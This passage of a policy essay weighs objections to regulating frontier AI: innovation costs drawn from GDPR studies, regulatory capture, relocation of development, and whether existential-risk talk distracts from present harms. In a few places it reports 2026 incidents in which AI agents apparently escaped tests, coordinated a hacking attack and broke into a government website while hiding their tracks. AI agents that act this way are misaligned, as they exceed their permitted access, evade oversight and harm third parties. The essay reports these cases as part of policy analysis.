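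Events in 2026 give some support to the fear that regulation will tighten. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan rated a rumoured system of voluntary government tests before release as a fairly mild measure. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within a few weeks the government had used it to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. This is one case, and it involved executive discretion, which Kapoor and Narayanan list among the marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. A statute with narrow duties would give officials less room to shape releases in this way.

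Resilience makes hospitals, schools and taxpayers pay for protection against risks that AI companies create, so it leaves in place the externality described in the case for regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that the approach imposes no costs on those companies. Resilience also needs many agencies and legislatures to cooperate over years, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this. If that doesn't change, the choice may be between an imperfect rule on developers and an unfunded resilience programme.

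The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models. They had also trusted companies to take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for more investment in AI control, the methods that keep an agent within limits even if it misbehaves, and for standards on how AI companies govern themselves.

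They still hold much of their original position. They prefer defences against specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, to general measures against rogue AI. They also argue that the incidents fit their expectation of gradual change, because the public learned of the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This is evidence for a strategy of learning from small accidents, but it comes only from hacking. It gives little reason to expect that smaller accidents would also precede a serious one involving a pathogen.

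The revision removes the main premise of the argument against rules on development, that little can go wrong before release. Even the original essay endorsed several such rules. It recommended transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, because it held that these would help whatever AI turns out to be. The essay's position differs from that of the supporters of California's law far more on the future of AI than on these measures.

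### Benefits that come late or never

Drug regulators face hearings and headlines when a drug they approved kills a patient, but nothing comparable when they delay a good drug, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Chisholm argues that AI regulators would have the same incentive to err towards delay, and gives drones as a current example. American rules require operators to keep their drones within sight unless they get a waiver, and a 2025 proposal to relax this had still not taken effect in October 2026. Caution about one danger can also prolong a worse one. Chisholm says that overregulating nuclear power has prolonged the use of fossil fuels, which are more harmful.

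In *Prioritize real benefits over speculative harms*, Harsimony (2026) proposes a rule of thumb that a technology with clear benefits and only predicted harms should be allowed to continue until concrete harm appears. Under this rule, self-driving cars, which passengers like and which crash less than human drivers, should not be delayed by speculation about congestion. Harsimony also applies the rule to AI development, and counts the Hugging Face attack as having done virtually no harm to its victim, but grants that some risks may be large enough to override the rule.

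The rule applies when the benefits are concrete and the harms are speculative. That describes models people already use, so the rule gives a good reason to leave today's chatbots on the market. The benefits of a model that hasn't been trained yet are speculative too, and Harsimony says in a footnote that one then has to weigh the two sides properly. The rule therefore gives no particular reason to exempt the next training run from oversight.

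The harm from delaying a model depends on whether later steps have to wait for it. Suppose paperwork delays a new model by two weeks, and the model would lead to a treatment that saves 5,200 people a year. If every later step waits for the model, the delay leads to 200 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. If the treatment would wait years for clinical trials no matter when the model arrived, the delay may cause no deaths. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that progress is usually limited by adoption rather than invention, which implies that a short delay at the frontier does little harm. Someone who expects the next model to transform medicine within months should think delay is very harmful, but a model that powerful is also more dangerous. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off.

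Slowing one kind of work also frees resources for another. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has considered how governments might control the pace at which AI research is automated. If that research passed a danger threshold, governments would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Its analysts note that under this policy AI could still improve much faster than it does today, and innovation as a whole need not slow. The proposal is untested, and a company that leads in research may not want to use its computing power to make an older model easier to use.

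### What earlier rules have cost

The best evidence that technology regulation suppresses innovation comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and places duties on almost any organisation that handles that data.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Few developers can predict which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never built would probably have been hits. Using a model of demand and entry, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law reduces the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the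 value of the extra privacy. The study had no clean comparison group because almost any app in a global store can have European users, and other changes in the store around the same time could explain part of the drop.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, EU companies made 17.6% fewer deals a week relative to American ones, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. These figures cover only the first months, when investors were most unsure what the law required. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moved a million dollars from Berlin to Boston, Europe would lose one million, but the gap between Europe and America would grow by two million.

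These effects are large, but they are a poor guide to what the frontier laws would do. GDPR imposed costs on all developers, even a student with one app and no income, and many such developers gave up. The heavier duties in California apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The studies would be a good guide to a law that required every AI start-up to get a licence. They may also be relevant to small companies that build on big developers' models, which would suffer indirectly if those developers responded to regulation by raising prices or withholding models.

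Direct estimates of what AI laws cost vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The European Commission paid for a 2021 study by a group that included the think tank CEPS, and used it to support its proposal for the EU AI Act. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) used that study's figures to estimate that the law would cost €31 billion. Mueller was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that he had applied a worst-case rate, meant for firms that did not already follow any of the required practices, to far more AI than the law's strict rules would cover. Rinehart (2025), of the donor-funded American Enterprise Institute, asked several AI models to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work it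 would involve.

| Estimate | Funding | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's study | European Commission | One "high-risk" system worth about €170,000 | €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification |
| Mueller | Think tank with technology-company donors | The whole EU economy over five years | €31 billion |
| Rinehart | Think tank with private donors | One developer's first year under New York's bill | Roughly 1,000–3,000 hours of work |

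The two European estimates mostly concern rules on use, such as those for hiring software, so only Rinehart's directly concerns development. His method is crude, and the legislature's version of the bill later changed. But even 3,000 hours at $300 an hour would cost $900,000, less than 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that California's heavier duties cover.

Hours of paperwork are easy to count, but no compliance estimate includes slower research. OpenAI accepted slower research when it tightened its controls after the July attack. A law that led to the same controls would slow research by the same amount, although part of the slowdown would come from precautions that a careful company would take anyway.

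### Who captures the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Opponents of AI regulation usually have in mind a large company that welcomes rules because its rivals can't afford to follow them. Chisholm argues that large companies can absorb compliance costs that put start-ups out of business or scare them off. prof serious wonders whether talk of AI's dangers might help incumbents in the same way, and others suspect that the companies promote talk of extinction to avoid rules on their current products.

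Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied GDPR's effects by tracking which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, the sites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

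AI would be a concentrated industry even without regulation. CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank, finds meaningful concentration among both the companies that build models and those that supply the infrastructure. It warns that mergers between the two kinds of company and circular financing deals may make this worse. The state laws work slightly against concentration because they put their heavier duties on the largest developers. A licensing system that covered every developer would help incumbents much more than these laws do.

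Supporters of regulation also complain of capture, but they mean that companies lobby for weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they predate the state laws, so the study is better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much they change it.

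People and companies in the AI industry now fund political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million during 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Opponents of regulation can cite Anthropic's gift as an example of an incumbent paying for barriers to competition, while supporters can cite Leading the Future as an example of the industry paying to avoid rules. These contributions don't establish the donors' motives, since a company that sincerely feared its own technology would fund the same causes as one that hoped to burden its rivals.

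The details of what companies ask for are better evidence of their motives. If a company wants rules to keep competitors out, we would expect it to lobby for licences and for duties that apply to small competitors. Once such a law passes, we would expect fewer new developers to enter the market and the leaders' share to grow. Lobbying for exemptions, delays and high thresholds is what we would expect from a company that wants weak rules, and we would expect bills to lose their most expensive duties before they pass.

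So far, the record in the states looks more like a weakening of regulation. California's bill lost its audit requirement, and the state laws exempt small developers from the heavier duties. But legislators may have had their own reasons for these choices, and a bill's history doesn't show who asked for each change. Public records of the amendments each company requested would help a great deal, as would a comparison, some years from now, of how many developers entered the market in places with and without such laws.

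One proposal from 2026 fits both accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that would write California's, New York's and Illinois's rules into federal law and then preempt the states, so that they could no longer regulate the matter themselves. A company might propose this because it sincerely accepts the rules and wants to avoid dealing with fifty versions of them, or because it expects the states to get stricter and wants to keep the rules as they are. These motives can be told apart by whether the federal text keeps Illinois's independent audits, the strictest of the state duties, and whether it lets a federal agency tighten the rules later.

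### If development moves elsewhere

The last objection is that strict rules in one country push AI development to another. The country that regulates loses jobs and influence, and the world is no safer because the same work continues under a laxer government. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay of May 2026, makes a military version of this argument. It disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI is normal technology and argues that, because AI is exceptional, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries accelerate their offensive ones.

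This argument combines the fear that an American company will move to escape American rules with the fear that it will stay, slow down and fall behind a foreign competitor.

If compliance costs anything like Rinehart's figure, no large developer would relocate and give up its staff and data centres to avoid it. Relocating may not exempt a developer anyway, since a government can regulate whatever a company sells in its market. The EU AI Act, for example, covers developers based anywhere if they offer their models in the EU. But market rules have the least force over unreleased models, which are the strongest reason to regulate development, and would not have reached the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A government could make access to its market conditional on how a company runs its laboratories everywhere, but it would have trouble checking whether the company complied.

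A pause, by contrast, would give developers a strong reason to train new models in another country, because they couldn't train them at home. The GDPR investment study suggests that money may respond quickly to regulation, but it can't show how much moved, because it measured the gap between Europe and America without tracing individual investors. Better evidence would come from comparing the locations of new training runs, data centres and research staff before and after a law takes effect.

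A few weeks of delay matters more to a country's lead if its rivals are close. Kapoor and Narayanan think that foreign governments can match the leading models within months, so a country that paused for long would probably lose its lead. Reporting accidents and containing tests take much less time. They may also protect a lead, since containment makes it harder for a model to escape and good security makes it harder to steal. Jackson (2026) expects the contest to be long, so *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy.

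The threat of foreign competition is also useful to AI companies whether or not it is real. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, talk of a race with China shields American firms by making any demand for accountability look harmful to the national interest. This is a reason to ask for evidence that companies would relocate, but it doesn't show that the threat is invented. Relocation also wouldn't protect people in the country that companies leave. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website from an American company's systems, and an agent in a country with no AI rules could do the same to a hospital in California.

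## The argument that speculative risks distract from present harms

Unlike the objections so far, the distraction argument depends on resources being scarce. Time, money, expertise and attention devoted to catastrophes that may never happen are not available to help the people AI harms today.

The argument became common in the spring of 2023. That March an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Four of the paper's authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" steered debate towards imaginary machines, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's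 *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In June an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply by the philosopher Huw Price, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

The argument also has supporters in the AI industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions.

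People who call existential risk a distraction may mean any of four things:

- Talk of catastrophe uses up public and political attention.
- Work on catastrophe uses up money and talent.
- Companies talk about distant dangers to avoid rules now.
- A focus on catastrophe decides whose expertise counts.

A critic may hold one of these views and reject the others, and evidence against one may not touch the rest.

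### Attention, money and talent

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that public attention could run short because people take cues from one another about what to worry about, and so tend to focus on a single subject. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, argues that the choice of subject matters because a reckless or malicious person could, with AI's help, cause whatever harm a rogue AI might, and much sooner.

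But attention to AI can grow, since someone with no interest in the subject may read a frightening story about extinction and then start reading about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract individual readers from present harms and found that they do not. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this result does not show what happens to institutions' agendas and budgets.

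Money, talent and legislative time are limited. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. They compare AI with asteroids. A large asteroid has struck before and another could end humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting the next one because a strike is unlikely and problems such as climate change are more pressing. They also compare worry about human extinction from AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. In that argument, an infinite harm outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely the harm is.

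The asteroid comparison assumes much of what the two sides dispute. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike from craters and sky surveys. Nobody has a similar record for advanced AI, so calling its risk "low" is a judgement others can reasonably reject. The objection to assuming infinite harm is sound, but it doesn't refute the view that there is a 5% chance of very large harm.

Richards and colleagues object to making the risk of extinction a global priority, but they don't want to stop research on existential risk. They think some of it would help now, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems. They also warn that rules designed for a distant danger can obstruct other rules. A limit on publishing AI models might help to contain a rogue system, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. That would hinder present-day regulation even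 if no money or staff were diverted from it.

### Companies that prefer distant dangers

In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that AI executives have to describe AI as transformative to raise capital, but that the more transformative it is, the weaker the case for letting private companies guide it. Mulgan, who writes on public policy, says they escape this problem with a playbook of seven moves. One is to fund university ethics centres, which absorb bright people who might otherwise work on enforceable rules. Another is to issue vague statements about existential risk, which divert journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright abuses.

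Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, has argued that talk of futuristic risks distracts from what really scares the companies, which is "Regulation today". Gebru made a similar charge in an October 2026 interview, summarised in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that AI companies market their products as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby to regulate themselves so that existing laws don't hold them liable. Two days before the interview, leading AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026).

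The evidence goes against one part of this charge, that people in AI companies are insincere when they warn of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) scorns predictions of extinction but accepts that many people in the leading companies believe them. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that their fear "is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, agreed, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

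But people can still benefit from a belief they hold sincerely. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that AI could end the world conclude that it must be worth investing in. He offers no comparison that would separate this effect from investors' enthusiasm for products that people were already buying.

The evidence so far is mixed on the claim that talk of catastrophe is a way to avoid rules. The federal government has settled for voluntary arrangements, as Mulgan and Gebru would expect, but the states' frontier AI laws are binding, and people who feared a catastrophe helped argue for them.

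This version of the argument also gives little support to opponents of regulating development. Mulgan complains that companies offer research on model safety as a substitute for legislation. A law that required companies to contain dangerous tests, and penalized those that didn't, would defeat the strategy he describes.

### Whose expertise counts

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in June 2023 that the AI industry risked having too much influence over the rules for AI. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2023), that meaningful regulation would come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm", which in her view meant privacy laws and organised labour. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* covers a paper by academic ethicists who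 likewise complain that technology leaders and celebrities monopolise the debate.

Some people who warn of extinction have openly ranked that risk above present harms. In an interview excerpted in Hasnain's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, a journalist told Whittaker that Geoffrey Hinton had described Gebru's concerns as less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker called it stunning that anyone would say this about harms that fall hardest on groups such as black people, women and disabled people.

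Funders can also decide who counts as an expert. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, came to prioritise AI safety. Its leader at the time, Holden Karnofsky, concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and staff at MIRI. A funder that believes this will tend to pay a small group of people, and its grants may turn that group into the recognised field.

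Müller and Spielkamp describe this influence in politics in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that the funder had access, but it doesn't show what Heinrich would have done without the fellow, and the Senate's interest in AI grew greatly in 2023 for other reasons.

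Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that industry experts are less reliable commentators on AI because they work in it. That is a fair reason to discount their forecasts of how society will change, but it would be a mistake to discount their reports about their own systems too. Outsiders know about the message board where OpenAI's agents organised their attack only because OpenAI had records of it.

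### From talk of extinction to distraction

Newspaper articles seldom explain how discussing one risk would reduce action on another. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, tried to reconstruct the missing steps as two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

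Swoboda and colleagues examine each effect by asking whether it happens, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could support work on both kinds of risk |
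| Executives dominate and seek self-regulation | They are prominent, but academics and civil society take part too | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could, but companies in many industries do the same |
| Companies steer debate to the future | Limited evidence; they also respond to current scandals | Probably not; OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting any risks | To some extent, if companies played down current harms |
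| Politicians legislate for future AI | Little sign of it by 2024 | No; California's governor vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the four effects would not necessarily add up to distraction. One cause does not always lose the attention and resources that another gains, and interest in an enormous risk may lead people to examine smaller ones. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and abusive content from training data, for example, might do much to reduce present harms but nothing to reduce existential risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

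One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. This affiliation, which is disclosed in the paper, is a reason to check how the examples were chosen, though it doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong.

Some of the examples are out of date. When the paper appeared in January 2025, no American state had a law on frontier AI developers, but three have since passed one. Politicians now write laws about catastrophic risk, which weakens the last row of the table. Whether those laws displaced others is a separate question.

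The question about causes also misses part of what the critics allege. Mulgan claims that companies which already had power use talk of extinction to keep it, not that such talk gave them their power. An executive who would have lobbied for self-regulation anyway may lobby more successfully with a story about dangers that only engineers understand. Testing this would require comparing the success of lobbying with and without the story, which nobody in this dispute seems to have done.

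The reconstruction also omits the simplest way that speculative risks could distract from present harms, which Richards and colleagues describe. If a foundation spends money on speculative risks, it cannot spend the same money on present harms, regardless of what executives say in public.

### When spending on speculative risk is a net loss

The claim that speculative risks divert resources from present harms holds only if three things are true. Money or time must be limited. Work on speculative risk must replace work on present harms rather than something else. And the speculative work must do less good than the work it replaces.

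A short formula brings these together. Suppose somebody spends one more dollar on speculative AI risk. Let *d* be the displacement share, the part taken from present harms. The rest, 1 − *d*, would have gone elsewhere, perhaps to malaria research or a company's advertising. Let *p* be the good that a dollar does when spent on present harms, *o* the good it does in those other uses, and *f* the good it does when spent on speculative risk. The spending is a net loss when

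*d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *o* > *f*.

The comparison is between the good a diverted dollar would have done in its original use and the good it does now. The same comparison applies to an hour of a committee's time.

The following numbers are invented. In both cases, a dollar produces 5 units of good if spent on present harms, 3 if spent on speculative risk and 2 if spent on other uses. The cases differ only in the displacement share, the fraction of spending on speculative risk that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

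| | Foundation shifts grants within its AI budget | AI company hires more safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement share (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Good given up per dollar | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 |
| Good done per dollar (*f*) | 3 | 3 |
| Result | Net loss of 1.4 | Net gain of 0.7 |

The foundation should not have changed its grants, but the company was right to hire. With these values, the conclusion changes when the displacement share exceeds one third. The company's spending also took a little from work on present harms, so showing that a decision diverted some resources is not enough to show that it was a mistake.

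Some spending helps with both kinds of harm, which raises *f*. Brauner and Chan pointed out in TIME in 2023 that audits had already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that evade human control. A rule that obstructs other rules, as Richards and colleagues fear, lowers *f*. All these values tend to fall as spending grows, because funders usually pick the best projects first. The first million dollars spent on a neglected danger may therefore be well spent even if the thousandth million would be wasted, which is roughly the position of Richards and colleagues.

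### Why the size of the risk decides the argument

If only *f* changes in the example, someone who thinks that work on catastrophic risk does 10 units of good per dollar will approve of the foundation's decision, even if all the money had come from present harms. Someone who thinks it does 1 unit will condemn the company too, even if work on present harms lost no money. The displacement share can change the verdict only for people who put *f* between 2 and 5.

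Estimates of *f* can differ by far more than estimates of the displacement share, which must lie between zero and one. Suppose $100 million of safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. If it lowers the chance by one in a thousand, it saves 1,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each. If it lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves one life on average, at $100 million. We have no record of past disasters from which to judge which figure is closer.

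People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe will usually also disagree about whether work on that risk is a distraction, and better data on budgets won't settle the disagreement. If everyone agreed that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everybody within a few decades, hardly anyone would call work on the risk a distraction. Work on a risk that everyone considered negligible would be a waste wherever the money came from. This is why some people who work on existential risk think the dispute over distraction draws attention away from the question of how likely a catastrophe is.

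Academic critics of existential risk rely on the same link. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about AI catastrophe may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that because the warning signs have not appeared in sixty years, people should become more sceptical of near-term catastrophe and govern job losses, bias and concentrated power instead. This reasoning is sound in form, since the absence of predicted signs should lower an estimate of *f*, but it also means the estimate should rise when signs do appear. The paper came out seven months before agents escaped OpenAI's tests.

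Two concerns compete in earnest when someone has to divide a fixed budget between them, as when a food agency must send its only inspector to either the slaughterhouse or the dairy. Unlike most newspaper readers, an AI regulator with five investigators is in this position. Public attention is always limited, but that alone doesn't explain why concern about speculative AI risks competes with concern about present harms. Few people say that concern about contaminated meat distracts from concern about contaminated milk, and a scandal over one probably makes editors and inspectors more interested in the other.

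Causes can also compete because their advocates are rivals. The best-known campaigners on AI extinction risk and on AI discrimination are often different people who distrust each other's judgement, whereas campaigners against contaminated meat would generally welcome cleaner dairies. When a government treats extinction as urgent, it raises the standing of those who warned about it on every other AI question too. Each side then has reason to resent the other's success, even if that success takes no money from its own cause. On this reading, the complaint about distraction is largely about authority, which would explain why people make it even where no budget is at stake.

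### Harm that does not depend on the size of the risk

Critics can answer that even if the risk of extinction is real and *f* is large, it would be wrong for a handful of companies to write the rules, or for governments to exclude the people AI already harms from the discussion.

Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying a guessed probability by the value of countless future lives. They argue that these probabilities are experts' personal opinions presented as if they were measured frequencies. The calculation looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, yet it leaves out whatever is hard to count, such as dignity and autonomy. They grant that work on near-term and long-term risks could in theory support each other, but believe this stops being possible when one side's calculation guarantees that its cause always takes priority.

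They are right about calculations with infinite or nearly infinite stakes, because no evidence about present harms could change the result. But comparing *f* with its alternatives doesn't require such stakes. A legislator can count only people alive today, or only accidents on the scale of California's threshold of fifty casualties, and still ask what the money would have done elsewhere. Even without the comparison, the regulator with five investigators still has to decide where to send them.

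Legal rights can limit how an agency divides its resources between present harms and speculative risks. If the law entitles a rejected job applicant to have a complaint investigated, the agency shouldn't drop the case because it calculates that regulating frontier models would do more good. This is a reason to protect existing enforcement from cuts, but not to oppose a law on AI development that comes with its own funding.

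Müller and Spielkamp also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe. Violations of rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies could fail to cooperate against an existential threat. If this is right, *p* is larger than it looks, because protecting rights now also lowers the chance of disaster later. They admit that the idea needs empirical research. This chain of events is no easier to measure than the risk of losing control of AI, so anyone who finds one too speculative to act on should find the other too speculative as well.

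The complaint about who influences AI policy calls for different remedies from the complaint about funding. Moving a grant from AI safety to AI ethics would not stop executives from dominating a hearing. Inviting unions, patients' groups and civil-rights lawyers to the hearing would help, as would disclosing who pays legislative staff. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could support both measures.

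### Do present harms distract from catastrophe?

The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists possible retorts to this argument, including that the charge of distraction "is a distraction from the real issue of possible extinction". The reasoning is that extinction would affect everyone, while present harms affect some people, and that governments already have laws against fraud and discrimination but few against extinction.

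The same test applies to the mirror claim. Let *e* be the fraction of spending on present harms that would otherwise have gone to speculative risk. That spending is a net loss when *e* × *f* + (1 − *e*) × *o* is greater than *p*. This never happens with the values in the table, because both alternatives do less good than the 5 units from present harms. If *f* is set at 10 instead, it happens when *e* is greater than three eighths. The mirror claim therefore depends on the disputed size of the risk as much as the original does.

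In most cases *e* is probably small. A city that stopped paying lawyers to fight biased lending software would be unlikely to spend the savings on AI control research. The exceptions are also the cases where the original argument is strongest, such as a foundation's fixed budget for AI or a legislative session with one remaining slot, where taking up one bill completely displaces the other.

California's governor appealed to other harms when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in 2024. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he argued that the bill's focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. He also said that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, so it is unclear how much the concern about smaller models influenced his decision.

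The reply that existing laws already cover present harms was stronger in 2023 than it is now that three states regulate frontier developers. Existing laws also offer little protection when they aren't enforced. Fraud has long been illegal, but victims of AI-assisted fraud often lack an investigator with time to take the case.

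## Whether attention, money and researchers have been diverted

The evidence on diversion is best for public attention, because researchers can show different people different news and compare how they respond. They cannot observe what newspapers, foundations and graduate students would have done in the past few years without the warnings about AI catastrophe. The evidence is therefore worst for money and staff, which are harder to expand than attention when a new worry arises.

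### What frightening headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 4,800 Americans in June. For all three, they preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, another read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

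- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Hoes and Gilardi used only the capability measure in Study 1. They then realised that the question might mix up likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

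If talk of extinction distracts readers from immediate risks, people who read about it should rate those risks lower than the control group does. The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's. The P value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce a few apparent effects by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

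| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
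| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable of doing so.

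The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. Its P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, and a critic could fairly treat the two as equivalent. But Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly, since it included no Britons and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Still, chance is probably the best explanation for the fall in Study 2.

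The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants in Study 3 gave existential and immediate risks about the same impact ratings, which is strange if they took the question literally.

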